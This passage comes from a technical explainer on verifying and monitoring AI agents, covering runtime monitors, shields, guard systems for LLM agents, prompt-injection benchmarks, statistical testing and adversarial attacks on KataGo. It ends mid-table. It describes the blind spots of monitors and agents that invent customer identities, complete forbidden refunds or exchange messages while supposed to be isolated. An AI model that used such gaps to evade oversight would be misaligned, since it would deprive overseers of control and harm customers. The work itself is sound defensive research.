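The thesis of May 2026 moves the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof, and makes cybersecurity the first application. It calls timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow "less likely" and says the programme will focus on making society more resilient. ARIA now offers £20 million to three to six teams that will use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then try to break the software.

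None of ARIA's stated reasons for this change is that modelling the physical world had failed, though a critic could see it as a retreat to software, where Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds had already accepted that proofs are useful. The first-round projects continue, including one on medicine supply chains whose researchers interviewed more than 80 professionals before building their models. The thesis still lists energy and transport as later targets, and neural controllers as something its tools should handle. But the change suggests that ARIA will now produce less evidence on the claim that the critics doubt most. The programme is less likely to produce a demonstration in a complicated physical setting before it ends in 2027.

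### Cheap proofs of ordinary code

Proofs about software now take much less work than they used to. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes how much work they once took. The operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of code, and the main proofs about it take up about 165,000 lines. When its developers added one feature, updating the proofs took around a person-year.

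Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines and that the work took a few weeks.

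The project began with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and report any crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains how 239 of these tests became proofs. Each proof extends the no-crash claim from the inputs tried to every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote each proof, and the proof checker Rocq accepted or rejected it, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

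These proofs also have an environment model, which describes a RISC-V processor, the behaviour of Linux, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. Such a proof would miss the double refund because paying twice is not a crash, and because a program that does one thing at a time has no second conversation to interrupt the first.

Donaldson warns that a proof checker cannot catch a wrong specification either. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, a post for a company that sells verification, find that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Dickson had already predicted that AI would help with proving but that the greatest difficulties come before the proof. Ammann expects AI to help human experts write the models as well. Claude's proofs are strong evidence about proving but much weaker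 evidence about modelling, because existing tests supplied the properties and a computer is far easier to describe than a customer.

Proofs that take little effort are still very useful for the code around a learned agent. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs and timing errors. For the refund team, engineers could prove that the payment tool never pays twice and that no agent can reach the bank account except through that tool. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that even partial proofs of this kind substantially reduce the ways an agent could exploit the system around it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, began when agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages.

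Even if all the code around a learned component is correct, the component's own behavior remains unverified. Donaldson's Keystone project, which ARIA funds, aims to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. The specification is unusually clear, because a transformer computes its next token as a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. A successful proof would show that the software computes this function correctly. But the proof takes the trained weights as given, so it would be equally valid whether training had produced a model that refuses every improper refund or one that pays anyone who asks the retailer for money.

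### Allowing for a wrong model

Engineers who cannot find one correct model of the environment can require a proof to hold for every model in a set. Suppose the retailer considers three kinds of customer-side agent, for which the chance of an improper refund is 0, 0.1% and 5%. If 90% of agents are of the first kind, 9% of the second and 1% of the third, the average chance is about 0.06%, but this figure is useful only while the proportions stay the same. An agent that adapts can become the third kind, so the safer guarantee is the worst case, 5%. A larger set is more likely to include an accurate model, but its worst case may also be higher.

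Some conservative bounds need no model of the customer. If the refund tool's code caps payouts without human approval at $2,000 a day, unapproved refunds cost the retailer no more than that, whatever any agent writes. Honest customers will sometimes have to wait for approval. The bound also covers only what the tool does. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, without a world model a verifier can check only the relation between a system's inputs and outputs, not what happens afterwards.

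The retailer could also limit what the other agent can do, for example by accepting only forms with an order number, one of 20 reasons and one of three destinations. Each order then allows 60 possible requests instead of unlimited text, and a program can check the response to each. The retailer still cannot tell from a form whether the goods really arrived damaged, but the other agent cannot write a persuasive story in it. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme is funding related work on tools that let agents negotiate, generate and verify protocols.

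Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A 99% guarantee for 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in 100,000. The formula assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. Nobody knows how to estimate that limit when another agent is looking for the model's mistakes.

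Finally, a program can check during operation whether observations still fit the model. The retailer's program could hand an order to a person when it finds a second open conversation about it. Ammann gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, whose simulator represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, without a proven limit on the error. A monitor could compare the ball's real path with the simulated one and switch to a simpler controller when they diverge. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down unless it passes verification again. This would limit how long a proof could stay in use after another company updated its agent.

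Such checks work only for quantities that someone has chosen to measure, and some errors become visible only after they cause harm. For example, a customer-side agent can write like last year's customers until it finds a story that gets it an improper refund, and that refund may be the first sign that the model is wrong.

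## Monitoring and blocking actions at run time

A retailer can check how its own agents respond even if it cannot predict what customers will write. A runtime monitor needs neither the networks' weights nor a model of the customer, so it works as well for a rented language model as for a small steering network.

### From a formula to a monitor

The refund rule says that no agent may call the refund tool, r, before an agent has called the policy check, c:

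φ = (¬Call(r) U Call(c)) ∨ G ¬Call(r)

A program can turn this formula into a monitor by working out what each event leaves still to be satisfied. It uses two identities:

p U q = q ∨ (p ∧ X(p U q))

G p = p ∧ X(G p)

Each identity separates a condition on the current event from a condition on everything after it. A policy check makes the "until" half of φ true, so φ is satisfied. A refund call makes both halves false, so φ is violated whatever happens later. After any other event, such as an order lookup, the monitor still has to test φ on the events that follow. It therefore needs only three states: waiting, satisfied and violated. This makes it a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. It processes each event with one table lookup, even in a very long session.

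Suppose an agent checks order 17, refunds it, and then refunds order 18 without a check. The automaton raises no alarm, because it moved to "satisfied" at the first check and stays there. The formula is too weak. It should require an approval for the same order:

G ∀n (Refund(n) → O Approve(n))

Here n is an order number, ∀n means "for every n", and O means "at some earlier step". Three states are no longer enough, because the monitor has to remember which orders have an approval:

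| Event | Approved orders | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Look up order 17 | none | undecided |
| Approve order 17 | 17 | undecided |
| Refund order 17 | 17 | undecided |
| Refund order 18 | 17 | violated |

The monitor can reject the last call if it receives the call before the refund tool runs, but a monitor that only reads the log will raise the alarm after the refund has been paid.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic of this kind that can also express time limits, such as "an approval in the last 24 hours". An existing program, MonPoly, evaluates the formulas, so nobody has to write new monitoring code for each rule.

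### What a monitor can decide

A single event can refute a "never" rule, but no finite record can refute "every refund request eventually gets an answer". A finite record can't confirm it either, because the next request may not get an answer. Logicians call such a property *non-monitorable*, since the verdict would stay "undecided" forever. A monitor can confirm the simpler "this refund eventually arrives" but can never refute it.

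The usual remedy is to add a deadline. The requirement "Every request gets an answer within 24 hours" is violated at a definite moment if no answer has arrived by then. The end of a session also works as a deadline, because nothing more can happen in the session after it.

Some requirements compare sessions. For example, a requirement that customers with the same complaint get the same answer, whatever their name, can fail even though every session looks fine by itself, so a monitor would need to compare at least two sessions.

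The monitors of Kekatos and colleagues read messages, tool calls and tool results, but not the model's internal reasoning, so the record they check does not include an agent's motives. One agent may refuse a PayPal refund because company policy forbids it, and another because refusals have tended to end conversations sooner. If both leave the same record, every monitor of this kind treats them the same way. Such a monitor can therefore enforce specific requirements that follow from "serve people's legitimate wishes", but it cannot establish that an agent is trying to serve those wishes.

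### Shields for one robot and for many

A robot's shield has to intervene well before an accident, because braking takes time. The cart from the barrier-certificate example can stop in time if it is at least v(v + 1)/2 + 1 metres from the parked robot, where v is its speed. In this version, its network chooses after each move whether to brake by 1, hold its speed or speed up by 1.

Suppose the cart is 8 metres away and moving at 2 metres per step. After the next move it will be 6 metres away. It would then need 4 metres to stop at speed 2, but 7 metres at speed 3. If it sped up, the collision would not happen until three steps later, but no amount of braking could prevent it. The shield therefore blocks the acceleration now.

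If the world has finitely many states, a program can find the safe ones without a formula for the stopping distance. It starts with every state that is not forbidden and removes any state in which every available action might lead outside the set. It repeats this until no such state remains. Each state left in the set then has at least one action that keeps the robot inside it, whatever the environment does. If the program has removed the starting state, no shield can guarantee safety.

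In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues construct shields from temporal-logic specifications and describe two places to put them. A shield placed before the learning agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield placed after the agent corrects the chosen action only if that action would violate the specification. Both can protect the robot during and after training. A shield is computed from a model of the environment and not from the policy, so it stays valid when the operator retrains the network, but it does depend on that model.

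With several robots, the designer can build one central shield or several smaller ones. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues proposed both in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021). A central shield checks the joint action of all the robots and can apply the least disruptive correction, such as holding back one of two robots at a junction while the other crosses. But five robots on a floor of 100 cells have 10¹⁰ joint positions and 3,125 joint moves in each, or about 3 × 10¹³ combinations to examine. The central shield also needs an up-to-date report from every robot at every step.

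Each *factored* shield monitors a part of the state. If the floor is divided into 20 areas of five cells, with at most two robots in each area, an area has 25 pairs of positions and 25 joint moves, which make 625 combinations. The 20 shields together need to cover only 12,500 combinations.

Using separate shields causes difficulties at the borders between areas. A shield without information about the next area cannot check whether the cell across the border is free, so a robot may cross only after the neighbouring shield has accepted it. Each shield keeps its own area safe on the assumption that its neighbours follow this procedure, which is assume-guarantee reasoning again. If an area already holds two robots, its shield has to block others from entering, even when a central shield would have allowed them in. Four full areas can also block one another indefinitely. This deadlock satisfies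 the collision rule, and no single shield has enough information to detect it.

### Guarding a language-model agent

Guards for language-model agents check one tool call at a time, or look ahead using statistics or a written plan, because nobody can compute the safe states of a conversation with a customer.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write short rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, if an agent is about to transfer money (the trigger) and the recipient is not a family member (the condition), the user is asked for confirmation (the response). The response can also be to stop, run a predefined action or have the model reconsider. A programmer writes each condition as a small function.

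The tests covered programming agents, simulated household robots and self-driving cars. The household agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions without rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with them. The rules also prevented violations in all eight driving scenarios. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk they tested, so these results are weak evidence of how the rules would handle unforeseen hazards. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the household rules after seeing a tenth of the cases, its rules caught 71% of the risky ones. The rules for code also needed human attention. They flagged 333 programs, and the researchers, acting as the user, let 58 run because they were harmless.

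Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C checks each proposed call against formulas about the whole session and the retailer's database. A solver looks for a continuation of the session in which every rule holds, and Agent-C rejects the call if there is none. With an open-weight model, Agent-C has access to the next-token probabilities, so it can delete and regenerate part of a call. OpenAI and Anthropic do not expose all these probabilities, so for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again.

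Both models reached 100% conformance. The effect was largest on 17 retail tasks in which a simulated customer wanted something forbidden. Without a guard, Sonnet 4.5 followed the policies in 24% of these tasks and completed the harmful request in 29%. With Agent-C, it completed none of the harmful requests. The blocking did not make Sonnet less useful on ordinary retail tasks, where the share it completed within the rules rose from 76.5% to 80.5%.

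Agent-C should score 100% by design, since it refuses every call that breaks a formula. But a formula may not match the company's rule. For example, the formula that Kamath and colleagues print for the refund rule accepts any destination whose name contains "gift_card", not only gift cards already on the customer's account. By itself it would allow a refund to a stranger's gift card, so the refund tool has to exclude that case.

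The solver also applies a weaker test than a shield. A shield requires a safe action for every response of the environment, whereas Agent-C requires only that some acceptable continuation exists. Suppose an agent must eventually close every return case it opens, but may close one only after a manager approves. Agent-C lets the agent open a case because the manager might approve. If the manager refuses, the agent can no longer meet its obligation, and Agent-C marks the session as ending in an error. Agent-C's proof of compliance covers only sessions that end normally. Rules that depend only on earlier events, such as "confirm the customer's identity first", do not have this problem.

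*ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that estimates how likely an agent is to take a forbidden action later in a run. It groups the situations in recorded runs into a limited number of states and learns how often each leads to another. The result is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. For example, suppose that after a customer threatens to complain, the refund agent promises an exception in 20% of sessions, and half of these promises lead to a forbidden refund. The risk is 10% at the threat and 50% at the promise. A monitor that warns when the risk exceeds 30% would do so at the promise, before the agent calls the refund tool.

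*ProbGuard* bounds how far the learned probabilities may be from the true ones, given the number of recorded runs. These bounds assume that future runs resemble the recorded ones, which stops being true if the supplier updates the model or customers change their tactics. The tests involved self-driving cars and household agents, not customer service.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a graph of steps and conditions. The proof tool Dafny checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan never gets stuck, and that every path through it satisfies the policy formulas. In one example, a plan for cancelling a flight reservation looks up the booking, confirms that it is less than 24 hours old, and cancels it. Dafny rejects the plan because the policy also requires the agent to check that the passenger has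 not already flown, and the model has to repair the plan.

A monitor still checks each call during execution, because the agent may depart from its plan and some plans never pass all the checks. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the remaining steps of the plan to find another way to finish. The plan also helps in checking rules that require something to happen eventually, such as a rule that the agent must read a file back after writing it. A monitor cannot detect a violation of this rule at the moment of writing, but Dafny can verify that every path to successful completion includes the later read.

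On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria had no violations. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88% of airline tasks within the rules, compared with 56% for the best alternative guard, and 90% of retail tasks, compared with 47% for the model without a guard. On long tasks with files and documents, Opus completed only 19%. While auditing their results, He and colleagues corrected wrong formulas and added missing ones, so "no violations" refers to the revised rules.

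The guards differ in what makes them step in and in what they cost:

| System | When it steps in | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec (Wang and colleagues) | A rule's trigger and condition are met | Milliseconds per check. Safe household tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
| Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues) | No continuation could satisfy the formulas | 44% more time per ordinary task with Qwen3-32B |
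| *ProbGuard* | The estimated risk is high | Up to about 100 milliseconds |
| Soteria (He and colleagues) | The plan fails verification, or a call breaks a formula | With Opus 4.6, 1.7 to 2.5 times the price per customer-service task, but less than half on the file tasks |

### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report a much less encouraging result in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran 2,970 episodes of τ-bench with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In some episodes the model called tools directly. In others the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier that read each proposed action and could reject it. One version of the verifier had the company's policy rules in its prompt. The agent could revise a rejected action, but after the third rejection in a turn the system executed the last proposal.

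The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. The table compares the agents without a verifier and with the policy-aware one, as percentages of all tasks:

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
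|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Rates of safe completion were already close to zero without a verifier, so blocking did not make them low. The main drawback of the verifier was the extra computation, since agents with one used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as those without. Letting the third rejected attempt through made little difference, because it happened in only 28 episodes, and ending those episodes as failures would have changed the result of only one.

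Most violations by GPT-OSS-20B in retail involved invented identifiers. In one session, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. The share of unsafe completions hardly fell, so the verifier evidently missed most of these inventions. This is hard to reconcile with the 94% interception rate that Sah and colleagues report for the same model and domain. Elsewhere they count only three safety rejections for that model in retail, so the 94% may describe a narrow set of violations.

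Agent-C and Soteria did far better on related tasks, for several reasons. Their checks are programs that evaluate formulas, whereas Sah and colleagues' verifier was a small language model that shared the agent's weaknesses. The studies also define violations differently. Agent-C's identity rule accepts any email address that the database links to the order's owner, so an agent that guessed the right address would satisfy it. Sah and colleagues would count that guess as a violation. Finally, Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate customers, while Sah and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model.

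The small size of some agents is only part of the explanation. With Agent-C, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B completed 42% of retail tasks within the rules, up from 11% without a guard. Soteria's results also suggest that an exact monitor can turn rule-breaking successes into compliant ones. Gemini 3 Flash completed 38% of airline tasks within the rules with verified plans alone, and 62% when the monitor was added.

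Nobody has varied these factors one at a time on the same tasks, and Dantas and colleagues point out that the evidence for a verifier tax comes from a single study. That study is a good reason to avoid using a small model as its own verifier or judging a guard by the share of actions it intercepts, but it is not good evidence that exact blocking makes agents useless.

### How false alarms add up

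Kekatos and colleagues tested formal monitors on recorded attacks from AgentDojo and STAC, without running any agents. AgentDojo contains sessions in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent reads. STAC contains chains of tool calls that each look harmless but lead to a harmful last step. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring prior approval for one type of risky action, such as deleting data or paying money.

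The rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 STAC chains and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, an older model. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless sessions, or 29%. In just over half of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the alarm came before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier.

The false alarms arose because an AgentDojo user writes one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. A rule against payment without approval therefore prohibits every payment, and the monitor flags every legitimate transfer. τ-bench's policies, however, require agents to ask before changing anything, and in 52.5% of its recordings the customer gives permission before the agent makes a change.

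A more specific rule can reduce false alarms even without approvals. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that flagged only transfers to a payee who had not appeared in earlier account data. On the banking tasks, false alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless sessions, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. The rule lets the monitor distinguish a transfer to a regular supplier from a similar-looking transfer to an account number that appears only in the text of an email.

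Even a 24% false-alarm rate is too high for automatic blocking, partly because attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 sessions contained an attack, a monitor with the detection and false-alarm rates of the five general AgentDojo rules would raise about 7 correct alarms and more than 2,900 false ones.

Long tasks need very low error rates at each step. If a guard wrongly objects to a fraction p of harmless steps, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

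1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a guard wrongly blocks 0.5% of actions and its errors are independent, an agent that takes 100 steps has a 39% chance of at least one interruption. For three such agents, the chance that at least one is interrupted is 78%. Keeping the chance below 5% for a single agent over 100 steps requires an error rate of about 0.05%. Real errors tend to cluster, because a guard that misjudges one kind of action will misjudge it every time, so some tasks may run without trouble while others never finish. Exact rules about database entries avoid most of these errors, but a guard that has to interpret language does not.

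### Several agents

Software can check the messages agents send each other as well as their tool calls. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, put a checker between two negotiating agents. The negotiation protocol lists the permitted message types, such as offers, counter-offers and acceptances, and sets whose turn it is. The checker compares each message with these rules before the other agent receives it.

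In 30 trials per condition with each of two models, the structured protocol led to an agreement every time. Unstructured conversation succeeded in about 97% of trials with one model and 93% with the other, which is only one or two fewer agreements out of 30. Adding the checker made the outcomes less variable. In a third task, three parties had to divide goods fairly, and only 4% of attempts succeeded.

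The study's auction experiment illustrates that a message check cannot tell whether a bid matches the bidder's private value. The auction rules make it best for each bidder to bid exactly what the item is worth to them. One model did so in every trial and the other in only 3%, although its bids were close to that value. A checker can confirm that a bid is a valid number and arrives on time, but it has no access to the private value to compare the bid with.

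Some violations can't be detected from any single agent's record. Suppose that refunds without human approval may not exceed $2,000 a day in total, and four agents each pay out $600. Each record looks acceptable, but the total is $2,400. A monitor that receives all four agents' records can prevent this if it receives the record of each refund before approving the next. Other rules depend on the order of events. If two computers' clocks differ by a few seconds, a combined log may list a refund before the approval that actually preceded it.

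Agent-C's guarantee does not cover this situation, because Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data. That assumption can fail in a busy refund team, as it did when two simultaneous conversations led to a double refund.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested three guards against such changes. They used 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, with a scripted program as the other actor. The simplest guard blocks an action if anything in the system has changed since the agent looked. Another blocks it only if the relevant record has a new version number. The most selective guard checks the conditions that make the action safe at the moment the action writes to the database. For a refund, it would check that the order still has no refund and ignore a new delivery address.

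All three guards prevented every unsafe write that their declared conditions covered. But across 1,600 harmless changes, the first guard blocked the action every time, the version guard 80% of the time, and the selective guard never. The version guard was reliable only if the software had recorded the version number itself. When the guard used the number the model had written in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the changed record.

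The selective guard checks only the conditions somebody has listed. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside its list, and it blocked none of them. In the refund team, such a hazard might be a fraud warning that another agent has just placed on the customer's account. If the guard reads only the order, it will see that the order hasn't been refunded and allow the payment.

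## Testing and statistical bounds

Testing can reveal hazards that nobody thought to put on a guard's list. If thousands of test cases reveal none, the retailer has to work out how strong that evidence of safety is.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the team fails in a fraction p of cases, and each test is an independent random draw from those cases. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The tester can therefore rule out any p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

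(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the team fails in at most one case in 1,000. The 95% describes the method, not the probability that this particular team is safe. If the true failure rate were higher, fewer than 5% of testers who ran 3,000 tests would see no failures.

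A bound of one in 1,000 is weak for a busy system. A retailer with a million conversations a year could still pay 1,000 improper refunds. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million runs without a failure. A single failure in n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If engineers then fix the fault, the system has changed, so strictly speaking they have to start the count again from zero.

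The tests must also be independent. A tester could also reach 3,000 runs by writing 100 customer scripts and running each one 30 times. But if one customer in 200 has the kind of problem that makes the team fail, there is a 61% chance that none of the scripts includes it, however often the tester repeats them.

### Counting the groups

Now suppose an operator has ten variants of a robot's network and puts five robots on each floor. A floor can have several copies of the same variant, so what distinguishes one group from another is how many robots of each variant it has. Each group corresponds to a row of five stars and nine dividers, where the stars before the first divider are robots of variant 1, the next stars are variant 2, and so on. The row has 14 places, and five of them hold stars, so the number of groups is

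C(14, 5) = 2,002

where C(14, 5) is the number of ways to choose 5 places out of 14. With 3,000 runs for each group, the operator needs about 6 million runs. Twenty variants would form 42,504 groups. If each agent also has its own role, as in an office team, ten variants can fill five roles in 100,000 ways. The 12 tasks on which Shen and colleagues compared single models with teams could sample only a tiny part of such a space.

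Even 6 million runs are not quite enough, because if every group failed slightly more often than once in 1,000, about 100 of them (5%) would still get a clean record by luck. For 95% confidence in all 2,002 bounds at once, the operator can divide the 5% risk of error equally among them. Each group then needs about 10,600 clean runs, or about 21 million in total.

Picking a random group for each run requires far fewer runs than testing each group separately. However, 3,000 clean runs then bound only the average failure rate over all groups and provide little evidence about any one group. Two of the 2,002 groups could collide every time and add just under 1 in 1,000 to that average.

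The operator can also test variants in pairs. Ten variants form only 55 pairs, including pairs of the same variant, so testing them all would take 165,000 runs. This works if every failure involves just two robots, but it would miss failures that involve three, such as a robot backing away from one neighbour into another.

### When deployment differs from the tests

All these bounds apply to the mix of cases the tester drew from, but they can be adjusted for a different mix in deployment if the difference has a known limit. If no case is more than c times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate is at most c times as high, and the bound becomes 3c/n. For example, if the holiday season at most doubles the share of any kind of request, 3,000 runs without a failure still support a bound of two in 1,000.

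No such limit is available when partners adapt, for example when customer-side agents reuse successful stories. If customers tell a successful story in one conversation in 10,000, 3,000 random tests have a 74% chance of missing it. If their agents then use it every time, c is 10,000 and the bound is 10, which is useless because a rate cannot exceed 1.

### Searching for failures

A tester who expects failures to be rare can look for them deliberately. *Adaptive stress testing*, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed for aircraft collision avoidance, uses a learning program to choose the disturbances in a simulator. At the warehouse junction, these would be sensor errors and delays. The program receives a reward for causing a collision and a penalty for every unlikely disturbance, so it learns to find the most plausible ways for the robots to crash. The method produces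 a list of failures but doesn't estimate how often they happen.

*Importance sampling* estimates the probability of a rare failure by simulating it more often than it really occurs. Suppose two robots collide only if both their sensors miss the other robot and a wheel slips, and each of these three events independently has a probability of 1 in 100. The collision rate is then one in a million, too low to measure with a few thousand ordinary runs. The tester sets each probability in the simulator to 1/2, so about one run in eight ends in a collision. To correct for this, the tester counts each collision as (0.01 / 0.5)³, or 8 in a million, instead of 1. The result per run is then on average 1/8 × 8 in a million, which equals the true rate of one in a million. With this method, 1,000 runs are enough for a decent estimate.

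A related method, *splitting*, leaves the probabilities unchanged. The tester saves runs at the moments when the robots come unusually close, restarts from those moments, and multiplies the probabilities of the successive stages. For example, six stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each give a combined probability of one in a million.

Both methods can give an estimate that is much too low if the system can fail in a way the tester did not think of. Importance sampling also requires knowing the normal probability of each event, which an engineer can measure for a slipping wheel but not for a stranger's messages.

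If the danger comes from other agents, the tester can train an agent to trigger failures. For the refund team, this would be a customer-side agent rewarded only for obtaining improper refunds. Any improper refund it obtains gives the retailer a concrete failure to study. If it obtains none, what the retailer can conclude depends on how extensively the agent searched for a way to get one.

### How weak players beat KataGo

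The best-known case of this kind involves KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go. It learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained *adversarial policies*, which are agents built only to beat one particular opponent. Each started as a random network and played against fixed copies of KataGo, first an early version and then stronger ones. These policies could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

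The first attacker claimed one corner of the board and scattered a few stones over the rest. KataGo then passed, as if the rest of the board were already its own. The attacker also passed, which ended the game, and under the scoring rules KataGo didn't get the territory because the attacker's stones were still in it. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

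The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second attacker. This attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and captured it, because KataGo did not detect the threat in time. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move.

Amateurs can beat both attackers, even though the attackers beat KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. Human experts have also learned the ring strategy and used it to defeat several of the strongest Go programs.

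More self-play games would not have revealed the weakness. KataGo's public training run had produced 106 million games by autumn 2026, nearly all of them against itself, and an opponent that plays like KataGo almost never builds such rings. Tests of a multi-agent system may miss similar weaknesses if its agents meet only copies of themselves.

### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against these attacks. The first came from KataGo's developer, David Wu, who had added positions with rings of stones to its training. For the second, the researchers alternately trained an attacker against KataGo and KataGo against the attacker, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods.

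The first two defences worked well against the attackers KataGo had trained on. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
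| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new attackers used variants of the ring. The one in the first row found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. But training an attacker still took less computation than training the defended version. That attacker took less than 5% as much, and the one that still won 42% of games at the highest setting took 26%.

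Tseng and colleagues propose the amount of computation an attacker needs as one measure of robustness. A retailer could then report, for example, that an attacker with a certain amount of computing power found no reliable way to get an improper refund. Unlike the 3/n bound, this claim doesn't depend on customers behaving like the test cases, but it does depend on real attackers having no better methods and no more computing power than the tester.

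Later results are more encouraging but inconclusive. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers, which cut the ring attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 existing games and did not train a new attacker. Since the earlier defences had also done well against old attacks, this is only weak evidence of robustness. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions correctly, but he calls the underlying research problem "still unsolved".

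In August 2026, KataGo's main training run switched to transformer networks. KataGo's training site describes them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, but its ratings come from games between KataGo networks, and such games did not reveal the ring weakness. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked was a different and much weaker program, so its defeat does not prove that the new networks are vulnerable. Testing them would require training an attacker against them.

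### Bounds for one prompt

Language models choose each word partly at random, so a model can refuse a harmful request 1,000 times and comply the next time. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate bounds on the probability p that a model's answer to a fixed prompt is harmful. A program labels each possible answer as harmful or harmless.

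The upper bound comes from sampling answers and counting the harmful ones, as in the refund tests. The interval is two-sided, which splits the 5% risk of error between the upper and lower ends, so if none of the n sampled answers is harmful, the upper bound is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n.

Their main contribution is the lower bound, which they compute without statistics. All possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and the model assigns every branch an exact probability. Suppose the model starts an answer with "Sure" 1% of the time and then continues with something forbidden 2% of the time. This path contributes 0.0002 to p. A search program adds up the probabilities of the harmful paths it finds. The sum cannot exceed the true p, because unexplored paths can only increase the total.

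The tree is much too large to search completely. To find harmful paths quickly, the program compares the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, then favours branches that resemble the harmful ones. If the comparison is a poor guide, the bound is looser but still valid. For one prompt, the search found a low-probability token that was consistently among the model's ten most likely choices and led to harmful answers when the model picked it. Random sampling would almost never have revealed this.

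The experiments used two small open models and four dangerous requests:

| Model and request | Upper bound on p | Best lower bound on p |
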